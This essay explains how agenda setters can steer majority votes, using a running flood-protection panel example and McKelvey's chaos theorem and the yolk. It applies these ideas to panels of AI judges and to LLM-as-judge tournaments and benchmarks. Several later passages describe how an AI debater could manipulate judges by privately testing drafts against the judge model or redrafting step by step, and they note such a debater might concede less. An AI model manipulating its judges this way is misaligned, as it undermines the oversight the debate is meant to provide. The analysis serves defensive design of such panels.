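
The other orders in the table also elect the same answers as before. If a later answer beats the current one, a majority of judges will vote no and wait for something better. So when each answer beats the one before it, the panel rejects every answer except the last. Every member of the top cycle can therefore win under this procedure too.

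Answers outside the top cycle can sometimes win as well, because judges who want opposite things may both reject a compromise. In the levee-height example, three metres is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the chair takes the heights in the order three, four, five, two. Judge 1 rejects three metres in the hope of two, Judge 3 rejects it in the hope of five, and it fails. Four metres fails for the same reason. Judges 1 and 2 then reject five metres, so the verdict is two metres, although majorities prefer both three and four metres to two.

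Bredereck and colleagues point out that the successive procedure guarantees that a Condorcet winner wins only if it is in one of the last two places in the voting order. In that case, the panel won't accept any earlier answer while the Condorcet winner is still to come, and the Condorcet winner then wins the final vote. From an earlier place, it can win only if a majority ranks it above every remaining answer.

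When the answers lie on a line, the chair can remove this danger by going from one end to the other. If the order is two, three, four, five metres, only Judge 1 accepts two, and then Judges 1 and 2 accept three. Each judge starts voting yes when the list reaches their favourite, so the first answer to get a majority is the middle judge's favourite. Starting from five metres and going down gives the same result. The flood answers don't lie on a line, so the chair can't order them this way.

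### How easily a chair can find a favourable order

Ten answers can be put in more than three million orders, but a chair who knows the judges' rankings doesn't need to try them all. Bredereck and colleagues give a quick method for each procedure.

For the amendment procedure, the chair works out which answer in each pair a majority prefers, finds the top cycle and checks that the favoured answer is in it. The chair then finds a loop through all the answers in the top cycle and lists them so that each beats the one before, with the favoured answer last. Answers outside the top cycle can go anywhere in the order.

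For the successive procedure, the chair builds the order from the back, starting with the favoured answer in last place. The chair then finds an answer that the panel would reject if it came just before those already placed, puts it there, and repeats. If the panel would accept every remaining answer in that position, no order can elect the favourite. To elect two metres, for example, the chair puts it last and places five metres in front of it, since only Judge 3 prefers five to two. With those two still to come, four metres would get only Judge 2's vote, so the chair places it in front of them. Three metres then goes first for the same reason.

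With *n* judges and *m* answers, the computation grows roughly as *nm*² for the successive procedure and as *nm*² + *m*³ for the amendment procedure. An ordinary computer could handle hundreds of answers. An auditor who has the judges' rankings can use the same methods to list every answer that would have won under a different order.

A chair who knows only part of the rankings has a harder problem. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, study pairwise votes arranged in any tree, including a knockout, and allow some judges' votes to count for more than others'. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given answer would win under some order and some way of filling the gaps in the rankings, so no known method is fast on every large case. This difficulty offers a small panel little protection. If the chair of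 the flood panel knew two judges' rankings but not the third's, the chair would have only 24 possible rankings to check against 12 orders.

When there is a Condorcet winner, a chair cannot change the outcome of the amendment procedure by changing the order of votes, even with perfect knowledge of the rankings. Bredereck and colleagues tested how often order could matter on 135 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They calculated what share of the alternatives other than the original winner could have won under a different order.

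| | Lists of 3 or 4 alternatives (108 sets) | Lists of 7 to 242 alternatives (27 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | 0% | 3.5% |
| Successive procedure | 15.7% | 8.1% |

The zero means that all 108 shorter lists had a Condorcet winner. On those lists, the successive procedure could still elect nearly a sixth of the other alternatives, though each loses to the Condorcet winner in a direct vote. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that agenda control is usually impossible in practice and that parliaments would do better to use the amendment procedure.

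The second conclusion is easier to apply to a debate panel than the first, because the advantage of the amendment procedure doesn't depend on the data as long as the judges vote sincerely. The first depends on rankings from whatever data researchers had donated to the library, with between five and 14,081 voters in each set. A designer sends a question to debate because people disagree about it, and three or five judges can form a cycle that a larger group would not.

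### Dividing the list with a question

Michael Levine and Charles Plott had an opportunity to shape the agenda for a real vote, and they used it to steer the decision toward the outcome they preferred. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about these, and the club was going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

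A meeting could not vote on hundreds of fleets two at a time, so Levine and Plott's agenda divided them by attribute. Each vote settled one feature and eliminated every fleet that lacked it. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), they argue that such groupings strongly influence a group's choice, and systematically enough for a mathematical model to describe the effect.

The flood panel has only four answers, but it could also start with a question about their attributes. Suppose each judge votes for the group that contains their favourite remaining answer.

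| Opening question | Result | Later votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the town build a levee? | No (Judges 2 and 3) | X beats Y | X |
| Should anyone have to move? | No (Judges 1 and 3) | Y beats the two levees | Y |
| Should the town restore the floodplain? | No (Judges 1 and 2) | The two levees beat X, then Z beats W | Z |

Each question would be a reasonable way to open the discussion, and a judge might not notice that the choice of question decides the verdict. The slow levee can't win under any of these agendas, because they all leave the choice between the two levees to a direct vote.

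An agenda setter who uses such questions has to predict how judges will vote on groups of answers, because their rankings alone don't determine this. A cautious judge might vote against whichever group contains the answer they like least. If all three judges did this, the result of the levee question would reverse. Judge 3 would vote for a levee to avoid the buyouts, Judge 1 would vote for one to avoid the floodplain plan, and the immediate levee would win. Judges who try to predict the later votes may vote in some other way.

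A single meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Levine and Plott also ran several series of experiments in which they could vary the agenda. In their 1978 article, they concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that the boundaries of this range were not yet known.

The flying-club vote and the experiments first appeared together in the 1975 working paper, which Levine and Plott later split into the 1978 article and *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977). The three papers should therefore count as one body of evidence. They are good evidence that skilled agenda setters can sometimes control a group, but we can't infer from them how often an ordinary chair would succeed.

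The 1977 article also notes that groups often narrow the choice before any formal procedure begins, through a committee report, common consent or the chairman's decision. The flying club had discarded nearly all the possible fleets before it met. On a debate panel, a moderator who opens by asking "is this really about whether people should have to move?" may similarly narrow the choice without a vote.

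### Knockouts

In a balanced knockout, every answer has to win the same number of votes to become the verdict. Four answers can be drawn in three ways:

- If W meets X and Y meets Z, Y beats W in the final.
- If W meets Y and X meets Z, Y beats Z in the final.
- If W meets Z and X meets Y, Z beats X in the final.

The buyouts (X) and the slow levee (W) cannot win, because a winner has to beat two different answers and each of these beats only one. The chair can still choose whether Y or Z wins.

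With four answers, a balanced knockout can never elect an answer that every judge ranks below one of the others. Suppose W won although every judge preferred Z. Z would have beaten W if they had met, so Z must have lost to the other finalist in a semifinal. But W beat that finalist in the final, and every judge who preferred W to the finalist must also have preferred Z to the finalist, so the finalist can't have beaten Z.

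This protection disappears with eight answers. Suppose someone adds four useless proposals that every judge ranks below the original four. The chair puts W in one half of the draw with three of the useless proposals. In the other half, Y beats Z and X beats the fourth, then X beats Y. W reaches the final by beating only useless proposals, then beats X. An agenda setter who can both add answers and arrange the draw can therefore make the slow levee win.

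When the number of answers isn't a power of two, at least one answer usually skips a round. With three answers, a knockout is the same as the amendment procedure, so in the cycle of X, Y and Z the answer that skips the first round always wins.

### Tournaments among AI outputs

Developers sometimes have a language model write many answers to the same prompt, then hold a tournament to choose one. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had a model write eight answers to each question and ran a knockout among them. A panel of five AI judges decided each match by majority vote, each comparing the two answers on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. The judges saw every pair in both orders to limit position bias.

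Guan and Du tested whether the draw mattered by repeating the knockout with five random draws for each question. With answers from GPT-5.2, the share of correct winners ranged from 68.7 to 71.3 per cent on a chess task and from 36.6 to 40.9 per cent on competition mathematics. They explain that most problems have several correct answers among the eight, so if a bad draw eliminates one, others remain.

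This is reassuring for a developer who wants a correct answer and doesn't mind which correct solution wins. But a different draw may have replaced one correct solution with another without changing the score. That kind of change would matter to a panel choosing between a levee and a floodplain, because it would lead to a different policy.

Guan and Du also compared knockouts with longer formats on the chess task, in which the model must complete a legal move. A Swiss tournament pairs answers with similar records for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates none. Double elimination removes an answer after its second defeat. The last format compares every pair and chooses the answer with the most wins.

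| Format | Matches among eight answers | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|
| Single knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Every pair | 28 | 75.7% |

At least one of the eight answers was correct on 80 per cent of the 300 problems. Guan and Du conclude that the single knockout captures most of the available information, which is fair because a single answer without any selection was correct only 57.3 per cent of the time. But the knockout failed to select a correct answer on 30 of the problems that had one, and comparing every pair would have recovered a net 17 of them.

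The AI judges' individual preferences were consistent enough to make a knockout workable. For each judge, 89 to 98 per cent of the sets of preferences among three answers were transitive. The panel's majority votes could still form a cycle, however, because these figures cover each judge separately.

The aspects on which judges compared the answers mattered more than which answers were paired. When Guan and Du replaced the five aspects with five repetitions of "which solution is better?", the share of correct winners on the chess task fell from 70.0 to 61.7 per cent. A chair who can't influence the pairings may still have considerable power if they choose the judges' instructions.

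Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. The task closest to an open question was choosing White's best next move in chess, which a chess program scored. On that task, the longer formats did slightly worse than the single knockout for GPT-5.2's moves and slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The tasks involved no debate, so the results are most useful as evidence about how well each format works when judges occasionally make mistakes.

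### Comparing every answer with the same one

A panel can also fix one answer, compare each of the others with it, and adopt the one that gets the most votes. The fixed answer is often the status quo or an earlier proposal, which makes the procedure look neutral. On the flood panel, the verdict depends on which answer the chair fixes.

| Fixed answer | Votes for each rival, out of three | Best result |
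|---|---|---|
| W | Z 3, Y 2, X 1 | Z |
| X | Z 2, W 2, Y 1 | Z and W tie |
| Y | X 2, Z 1, W 1 | X |
| Z | Y 2, X 1, W 0 | Y |

A supporter of the buyouts (X) would want everything compared with the floodplain plan (Y), the only answer that X beats. The two levees (Z and W) would then get one vote each against Y and look equally good, although all three judges prefer Z to W. If the chair instead has everything compared with "spend nothing", all four answers win by three votes to none, and the panel learns nothing about which is best.

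The same problem affects tests of language models. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two popular benchmarks, save time by comparing every model with one fixed model, called the anchor. For *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected 22 models' replies to 750 prompts and had five AI judges compare every pair of replies. They then worked out how the models would have ranked with each model as the anchor.

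The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge and Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the anchor, the ranking closely matched the one from all pairs. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.957, equivalent to reversing 5 of the 231 pairs of models. With o3, the strongest model, as the anchor, tau fell to 0.818, equivalent to 21 reversed pairs. A second set of figures in the paper shows better agreement for both the best and worst anchors, but the same gap between them. The choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did.

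The reason is the same as for "spend nothing". On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Two models can be told apart on a prompt only if their results against the anchor differ. On average, the results differed in 45 per cent of comparisons with o3 as the anchor and 61 per cent with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

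Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor of middling quality when there are many models to compare. For two or three models, they recommend comparing every pair, since three models make only three pairs, and comparing each with an outside anchor would also take three comparisons. If there is a natural baseline, they suggest using it but drawing no conclusions about pairs that don't include it. A flood panel could reasonably ask whether each plan is better than doing nothing, as long as nobody ranks the plans by their margins.

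Choosing a middling anchor won't solve the problem on a single question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that a judge's preferences may form cycles on individual prompts, but expect the cycles to average out over hundreds of prompts. The flood panel has only one question, and its cycle of X, Y and Z has no middling answer. Using any of the three as the anchor helps the answer that beats it.

### The cost of comparing every pair

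The usual argument for these formats is that they save work. The table gives the number of majority votes needed for *n* answers. An AI panel would need more calls than this, because each judge has to vote separately and should see each pair in both orders.

| Format | Votes | 4 answers | 8 answers | 22 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure, knockout or fixed answer | *n* − 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
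| Successive procedure | at most *n* − 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Amendment procedure, then the winner against every answer it has not met | at most 2*n* − 3 | 5 | 13 | 41 |
| Every pair | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 231 |

With 22 models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 16,500 comparisons for each anchor and judge, against 173,250 for every pair. With four answers, using an anchor only reduces the number of votes from six to three. If each vote follows a separate debate, comparing every pair means holding six debates instead of three, which may still be a reasonable amount of work for a decision about a town's flood protection. If the judges hear all four cases together and then rank them, their ballots already contain all six comparisons.

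The time a procedure takes can matter as well as the number of votes. If a panel compares every pair, or compares every answer with a fixed one, it can hold all the votes at the same time because no vote depends on another's result. With eight answers, a knockout takes three successive rounds, and the amendment procedure takes seven successive votes.

A chair with a long list can get much of the benefit of comparing every pair by adding votes between the winner of the amendment procedure and each option it hasn't yet been paired with. In the order Z, Y, X, W, the slow levee becomes the verdict after a vote against only the buyouts. Two more votes would show that it loses to Y by two to one and to Z by three to none. If the winner also wins all the extra votes, it is a Condorcet winner, and no other order under the amendment procedure would have changed the result. If it loses any of them,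 there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won from any place in the order. The panel then knows that the order affected its verdict and that it needs a rule that doesn't depend on order.

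## McKelvey's theorem and how far a sequence of votes can move the result

Under the amendment procedure, no order of votes could have made "spend nothing" win on the flood panel. That limit gives little protection once the agenda setter may also write new answers between votes. Judges who vote honestly and make no mistakes can then end up with an answer they all like less than the one they started with.

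### Answers as points

Suppose a second panel of three judges has to set the town's yearly budget for flood protection. Each answer is a pair of numbers giving the changes in spending on levees and on the upstream floodplain, in millions of dollars. The answer (3, 2) adds $3 million for levees and $2 million upstream, and a negative number means a cut. Each judge has an ideal point, the answer they like best, and prefers whichever of two answers is closer to it.

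- Judge 1's ideal point is (0, 0), which leaves both budgets alone.
- Judge 2's is (6, 0), which adds 6 million for levees and nothing upstream.
- Judge 3's is (3, 5), which adds to both.

"Closer" means closer in a straight line. The answer (3, 2) is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.61 from Judge 1's ideal point, the same distance from Judge 2's, and 3 from Judge 3's.

The win set of an answer is the set of answers that beat it in a majority vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) use median lines to find win sets in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. With three judges, a line is a median line if it passes through two ideal points, or through one ideal point and between the other two.

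Suppose a straight line from an answer *x* crosses a median line at a right angle and ends at the reflection of *x*, which is equally far from the median line on the other side. Every point between *x* and its reflection beats *x* because it is closer to the median line. Every judge whose ideal point is on the median line or beyond it therefore prefers the new point, and with an odd number of judges, they are a majority.

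The horizontal axis is a median line here because it passes through the ideal points of Judges 1 and 2. Reflecting (3, 2) across it gives (3, −2), so any answer directly between these two points beats (3, 2).

### Why a Condorcet winner is so rare

If a median line does not pass through an answer, moving a small step from that answer towards the line gives a new answer that beats the original. An answer can therefore be a Condorcet winner only if every median line passes through it.

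Charles Plott worked out in 1967 what a Condorcet winner requires. Palfrey (2005), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, states the condition for an odd number of judges who all have different ideal points. The Condorcet winner must be one judge's ideal point, and the other judges must pair off so that the line joining each pair's ideal points passes through it. With three judges, all three ideal points must therefore lie on one straight line. If Judge 3's ideal point were (3, 0), it would be the Condorcet winner. Moving it to (3, 0.01), a difference of $10,000, would leave no Condorcet winner.

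For a panel of five to have a Condorcet winner, two pairs of judges must line up through the same point, and for a panel of seven, three pairs must. There is no reason to expect judges to balance so exactly, so an odd panel will almost never have a Condorcet winner when answers can vary freely on two or more considerations.

### The theorem

Suppose each answer is a point in a plane, judges prefer answers closer to their own ideal, and there is no Condorcet winner. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that for any two answers, there is then a finite sequence of proposals that begins with one and ends with the other, in which each proposal beats the one before. The top cycle therefore contains every answer in the plane, not just a few reasonable ones near the middle.

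The theorem also holds when voters' preferences aren't based on straight-line distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) assumed only that each voter's preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide even within a small region. Under those conditions, virtually every answer belongs to the same cycle, except in very special cases. Norman Schofield had extended the original result to other kinds of preferences in 1978, and it is now usually called the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem.

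McKelvey and Schofield each later calculated how many dimensions a question needs before Condorcet winners almost never exist, for rules that may require more than a bare majority. *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (Banks, 1995) showed that their proofs were wrong and corrected the numbers that followed from their method. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari, 1997) then derived exact values. The correction matters to a designer deciding how large a majority to require, but it doesn't affect the 1976 theorem, which assumes that there is no Condorcet winner.

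### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

In the proof, the agenda setter picks a median line and proposes an answer just short of the current answer's reflection across it. The proposed answer wins the vote, and the setter repeats the step with a different median line. If the setter chooses the lines well, each new answer lies further from the middle of the panel than the last.

On the budget panel, the setter starts from (3, 2) and reflects it across the line joining the ideal points of Judges 1 and 2, then the line for Judges 1 and 3, then the line for Judges 2 and 3. The table gives each answer's distance from the three ideal points.

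| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Vote against the answer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 | – |
| (3, −1.9) | 3.55 | 3.55 | 6.90 | 2–1 (Judges 1 and 2) |
| (−3, 1.7) | 3.45 | 9.16 | 6.85 | 2–1 (Judges 1 and 3) |
| (8.6, 8.6) | 12.16 | 8.98 | 6.66 | 2–1 (Judges 2 and 3) |

The town now spends an extra 8.6 million on levees and another 8.6 million upstream, more than any judge wanted for either. Each judge is more than twice as far from their ideal point as they were at the start, and would prefer to go back to (3, 2).

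Each judge was in the majority twice and in the minority once. Judge 1 gained 0.05 and 0.10 in the first two votes, then lost 8.71 in the third. A majority vote shows that two judges gained, but not how much each judge gained or lost.

The setter may not want such an expensive budget, but can use it to get a different one passed. Suppose the setter wants (−2, 0), a cut of 2 million in levee spending. Judges 2 and 3 would reject this if they could keep (3, 2) instead, but it wins against (8.6, 8.6) with the votes of Judges 1 and 2. This second vote illustrates the other half of the proof, which is that once the current answer is remote enough, a majority will prefer almost any chosen target to it.

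### What the setter has to rely on

McKelvey himself recognised most of the conditions that such a setter needs, as Feld and colleagues point out.

- The setter must know where every judge's ideal point is. A guess that is slightly off may put a proposal on the wrong side of a reflection.
- The judges must vote sincerely. They can hardly do otherwise if the setter reveals one proposal at a time, since they don't know what will follow.
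- The setter must be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however much they differ from one another, and to start from the existing answer instead of ending with it.
- The judges must act on very small differences. In the first vote above, (3, −1.9) passed because it was 0.05 closer to two judges' ideal points, an improvement of about 1.5 per cent.

The last condition suggests that a panel can defend itself by keeping the current answer unless a rival is clearly better. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, describe the extra closeness that a rival must offer as the "benefit of the doubt" given to the current answer. On the budget panel, (3, 0) is 0.61 closer than (3, 2) to what two of the judges want, and no proposal offers two judges at once a larger improvement. If every judge required more than that, no proposal could defeat (3, 2).

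The defence also protects bad answers. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson tested something similar in 1991 by charging every committee member a fee whenever a proposal passed. According to Palfrey, even a small fee creates an unbeatable outcome where none existed. But where there was already a Condorcet winner, the fee left final outcomes more scattered around it, and a few committees never left the poor outcome they had started from.

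### The yolk

McKelvey's theorem does not distinguish between panels without a Condorcet winner, whether they just miss Plott's condition or are nowhere near it. Feld and colleagues argue that the setter's power to manipulate the result varies gradually, and they measure it with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the panel. Its radius, *r*, measures how far the panel is from having a Condorcet winner, and is zero if it has one.

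For three judges, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. On the budget panel, its centre is (3, 1.7) and its radius is about 1.7.

No single vote can move the panel more than 2*r* further from this centre. If a median line passed exactly through the centre, reflecting an answer through it would leave the answer as far out as before. A median line can miss the centre by at most *r*, which shifts the reflection by at most 2*r*. Starting from a distance *d*, a setter with *k* votes can therefore get no further out than

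*d* + 2*kr*.

The answer (3, 2) is 0.30 from the centre and (8.6, 8.6) is 8.89 from it. With two votes, the setter could have moved the result no further than 7.1 from the centre, so the setter needed all three votes.

Now suppose that Judge 3's ideal point is (3, 0.01) instead of (3, 5). There is still no Condorcet winner, so by McKelvey's theorem the setter can still reach any budget. But the yolk's radius is now 0.005, so each vote can move the panel outward by at most 0.01, and moving it 9 units from the centre would take about 900 votes. Each of these votes would also depend on a judge who barely preferred the new budget, because at least one judge in the majority gains less than 2*r* ($10,000 here) whenever a vote moves the panel outward.

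The setter can easily move the result towards the centre, whatever the size of the yolk. From any answer more than 2*r* from the centre, the setter can get the centre adopted in one vote, and can reach any answer closer to the centre than the current one in at most two. Voting therefore tends to move the result towards the centre unless someone works against it.

A setter who keeps moving the panel outward has to make larger and larger leaps. In the example, the three proposals were 3.9, 7.0 and 13.5 units from the answers they replaced. Limiting how far a new proposal may be from the current answer would therefore restrict outward movement in particular. Feld and colleagues take a yolk of radius 1 and let each proposal be at most 6 units from the current answer. At a distance of 2 from the centre, the rule has no effect, and one vote can move the panel outward by 2. At a distance of 10,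 one vote can move it outward by at most 0.58, and at 30 by only 0.2. They suspect that such a rule would eventually stop outward movement in two dimensions, but not in three or more.

These limits barely constrain the setter if the yolk is as large as the spread of the judges' ideal points. Feld and colleagues expect it to be small compared with that spread, and probably to shrink as more judges join. If an odd number of judges, *n*, have ideal points evenly spaced around a circle, the yolk's radius is sin(90°/*n*) times the circle's, which is 0.50 for three judges, 0.31 for five, 0.22 for seven and 0.17 for nine. A panel of three is therefore unusually exposed to the setter's influence, so examples with three judges, including this one, make the setter look more powerful than usual.

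The added judges have to hold different opinions. A panel of nine made up of three identical copies of each of three AI models still has only three ideal points, and its median lines and yolk are the same as for a panel of three.

### Putting the default last

Many panels have a default answer that stands if they adopt nothing else, such as the current budget. McKelvey's setter begins with the default and moves away from it. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the default in the last vote instead, against whichever option survived the earlier votes. The verdict must then be either the default or something that beats it directly.

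If (3, 2) is the default on the budget panel and is voted on last, the setter can't get (8.6, 8.6) adopted. The three proposals can still lead the panel there, but (3, 2) then wins the final vote three to none. The setter has to settle for an answer in the win set of (3, 2), and the closest one to (8.6, 8.6) is about (5.6, 3.55). Earlier votes don't help get it adopted, so the setter might as well propose it immediately, in a single vote against (3, 2).

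In general, this rule keeps the verdict within *d* + 2*r* of the centre, where *d* is the default's distance from the centre. (If the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and the judges vote with foresight, the verdict can't be an answer that the default covers, which keeps it within *d* + 4*r* even when the default comes first.) The same rule would have protected the panel that chose among four flood answers from ending up with the slow levee (W). With the immediate levee (Z) as the default and last in the order, only the floodplain plan (Y) could have replaced it.

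This protection is weak when many answers can beat the default. Putting "spend nothing" last would rule out none of the four flood answers, because all four beat it. An agenda setter who can choose the default, or describe it as worse than it is, can make its win set large enough to contain almost any answer.

When people play this game for money, setters take less than they could. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller let one committee member, the setter, make a single proposal, which the committee then compared with the default by majority vote. In theory, the setter will choose their own favourite among the outcomes a majority would accept. Palfrey reports that setters instead tended to leave something for the others. An AI debater trained only to win might concede less.

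### Where committees actually end up

The best-known test of what happens without a Condorcet winner is Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Hersch and Houser, in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, quote Fiorina and Plott as saying that they suspected formal models of committees had little merit beyond logical rigour, and that they expected an easy negative result.

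In the design Palfrey describes, sixty-five committees of five people each chose a point on a blackboard. Each member received more money the closer the choice was to their own ideal point, and nobody knew how much the others stood to gain. Committees started at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could raise a hand and propose another point, and the committee then voted between that point and the current one. The session ended when a majority voted to adjourn. Two of the three arrangements of ideal points had a Condorcet winner. The third had none because the experimenters had moved one member's ideal point slightly.

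When there was a Condorcet winner, few committees chose it exactly, but most ended close to it. The Condorcet winner predicted the results better than any of the rival theories that Fiorina and Plott tried. When there was no Condorcet winner, the choices still clustered in much the same way. The small change in preferences that removed the Condorcet winner changed the results only slightly, although in theory it allowed a sequence of votes to reach any point on the blackboard.

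Committees that played for less money gave more scattered results. Group size apparently made no difference, because Plott later found the same pattern with committees of 23 to 45 people.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that majority voting drifts at random whenever there is no Condorcet winner, but it is weaker evidence about agenda control. Every member could make proposals, so anyone who disliked the direction of the votes could propose moving back. The arrangement without a Condorcet winner also differed only slightly from one that had a Condorcet winner, so the yolk was presumably small. In that case, Feld and colleagues' limits would predict central results even if one person had made all the proposals.

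Grofman and Godfrey describe two explanations of where committees end up, each of which accounts for about 90 per cent of the outcomes in a set of nearly a dozen experiments. One predicts that committees choose from the uncovered set, and the other that they choose points with small win sets, meaning points that few alternatives can beat. Both regions lie around the middle of the panel's preferences, so it is hard to distinguish the explanations using these experiments. Grofman and Godfrey point out that neither explains how a committee reaches these regions when it has infinitely many alternatives.

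### Who may block a proposal or end the voting

Palfrey reports that in experiments by Roger Kormendi and Plott, one of five committee members could block any proposal. The outcomes fell roughly along the line between the Condorcet winner and that member's ideal point, so the member could pull the result towards a favourite but not to an arbitrary point.

Deciding when voting stops is another such power. In *Stopping rules for majority voting*, Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018) repeated Fiorina and Plott's experiment on computers with 49 groups of five students. A randomly chosen member made the proposal in each round, and the students could not talk to one another. Some groups stopped by majority vote, others after 15 minutes, and others only when one voting member, the chair, decided to. The researchers chose as chair the member whose ideal point was furthest from the Condorcet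 winner, about 131 units away.

| Who ended the voting | Average distance from the Condorcet winner | Average distance from the chair's ideal point | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| The clock | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| The chair | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

The figure for timed groups would be 4.4 without one unusual group. In that group, the member with the distant ideal point held back the first proposal until time had almost run out, then proposed that point. That proposal would have paid three of the others more than the starting point did, but two of those three joined the fifth member in voting it down. One of them called the tactic "utterly repulsive". People may punish an obvious trick even at their own expense, which McKelvey's theorem does not allow for.

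When Dougherty and colleagues removed the Condorcet winner by moving one ideal point 15 units, the groups that voted on when to stop ended an average of 16.1 units from the old winner. This agrees with Fiorina and Plott's result. Groups with a chair again ended closer to the chair's ideal point than the others did.

The chairs benefited from having the power to stop the voting, but those who held out longer did no better than those who stopped early. One chair kept a group voting for 98 rounds. For a debate panel, the danger is probably a moderator who stops at a convenient moment, which is less noticeable than 98 rounds of voting. Fiorina and Plott had found that their own results were similarly sensitive to when the voting stopped. If they had ended each session as soon as a proposal had beaten five others, 17 of 40 committees would have reached a different decision, assuming the rule didn't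 change anyone's behaviour.

Committees may favour middle options less as they make repeated decisions. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees with fixed preferences made a series of decisions, and their choices moved away from the Condorcet winner during the experiment. Here too, removing the Condorcet winner made no noticeable difference. A panel that judges one debate after another might also change over time in ways a single session would not show.

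### Short lists

A debate panel usually chooses from a few written answers rather than from every point on a plane. A closed list may well have a Condorcet winner even if the full set of possible answers has none. Suppose the budget panel may choose only (3, 2) or one of the three judges' ideal points. Then (3, 2) beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the order of the votes makes no difference. The setter's route to (8.6, 8.6) depended on two intermediate answers that nobody wanted for their own sake, and a closed list leaves them out unless someone added them earlier.

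The reassuring experiments apply less well to short lists, however. In *Experiments on the Core* (1981), McKelvey and Ordeshook reported that when committees chose from a small number of separate alternatives, the existence of a Condorcet winner did not by itself determine what they chose. Eavey and Miller ran three-member committees in which the outcome that theory predicted differed from a fair outcome that gave something to everyone. Palfrey reports that eight of ten committees chose the fair outcome. Such an outcome is easy to spot on a short list, but it is unclear whether AI judges would look for one.

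### Debaters who can redraft

Letting debaters revise their answers between votes restores much of the setter's freedom. Although a text has no coordinates, it often contains numbers that a debater can adjust a little at a time, such as a budget, a deadline, the height of a levee or the compensation for each house. McKelvey's 1979 version of the theorem requires judges to respond smoothly to small changes, but not to measure distances. Real arguments also involve more than two considerations, so the drafter has more directions to move in.

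If only one debater may amend the current answer, that debater is in the position of McKelvey's setter. If both may, each can undo the other's changes, as the members of Fiorina and Plott's committees could. Feld and colleagues likewise regard McKelvey's theorem as most relevant where nobody competes with the setter. But without a Condorcet winner, every draft loses to some other draft, so a debater who cares only about winning will want to write the last one, just as a debater in a cycle wants to answer second.

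An AI panel also satisfies some of the theorem's assumptions better than a committee of people does. A debater with access to the same model as the judge can test drafts privately and learn the judge's preferences in advance. A judge that sees only the current pair can't notice that the answer has drifted, or change its vote in response to earlier manipulation. Long sequences are practical too. The 900 votes needed on the panel with the tiny yolk would take 2,700 calls across three judges, less than 1 per cent of the number that Rajput and colleagues made in their study of a single model.

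Tiny differences in what a judge gains are harder for the setter to exploit, because an AI judge's verdicts vary from run to run. A judge who gains $10,000 from a budget of millions may choose almost at random. This randomness helps only if a rejected draft stays rejected. Suppose one judge supports a draft, another opposes it and the third decides at random each time. The draft has an even chance of passing the first time, but a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A slightly reworded version should therefore count as the same draft.

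Closing the list before the first vote removes these opportunities, but it also prevents debaters from improving an answer in response to criticism, which is one of the benefits of debate. A designer who wants to keep revisions can fix the number of rounds in advance and finish with a vote between the final draft and the panel's starting answer. The budget panel would have unanimously restored (3, 2) in that extra vote.

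## Judges who foresee later votes, and agenda setters who adapt

The judges who ended up with the slow levee, and those who spent an extra 8.6 million on each part of the budget, had voted in each comparison for the answer they preferred. They might have voted differently if they had known which comparisons would follow. A chair could therefore try to protect a panel by announcing the whole agenda before the first vote. This helps if the agenda stays fixed, but much less if someone can choose each comparison after seeing the previous result.

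### Working backwards from the last vote

Suppose the immediate levee (Z) is the flood panel's default. The chair announces that the panel will first choose between Z and the buyouts (X), then between the winner and the floodplain plan (Y). Sincere judges keep Z in the first vote and replace it with Y in the second.

Judges who know the agenda and one another's rankings can predict the second vote. X would beat Y in that vote but Z would lose to Y, so the first vote is effectively a choice between X and Y. Judges 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so X survives the first vote and becomes the verdict, even though Z would beat it in a direct vote.

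Judges vote with foresight when they support the branch whose final result they prefer. The literature calls this sophisticated voting. Here it changes only Judge 1's first vote, which is enough to change the verdict. Judge 1 ranks Z first and X third, but votes for X because keeping Z would lead to Y, Judge 1's last choice.

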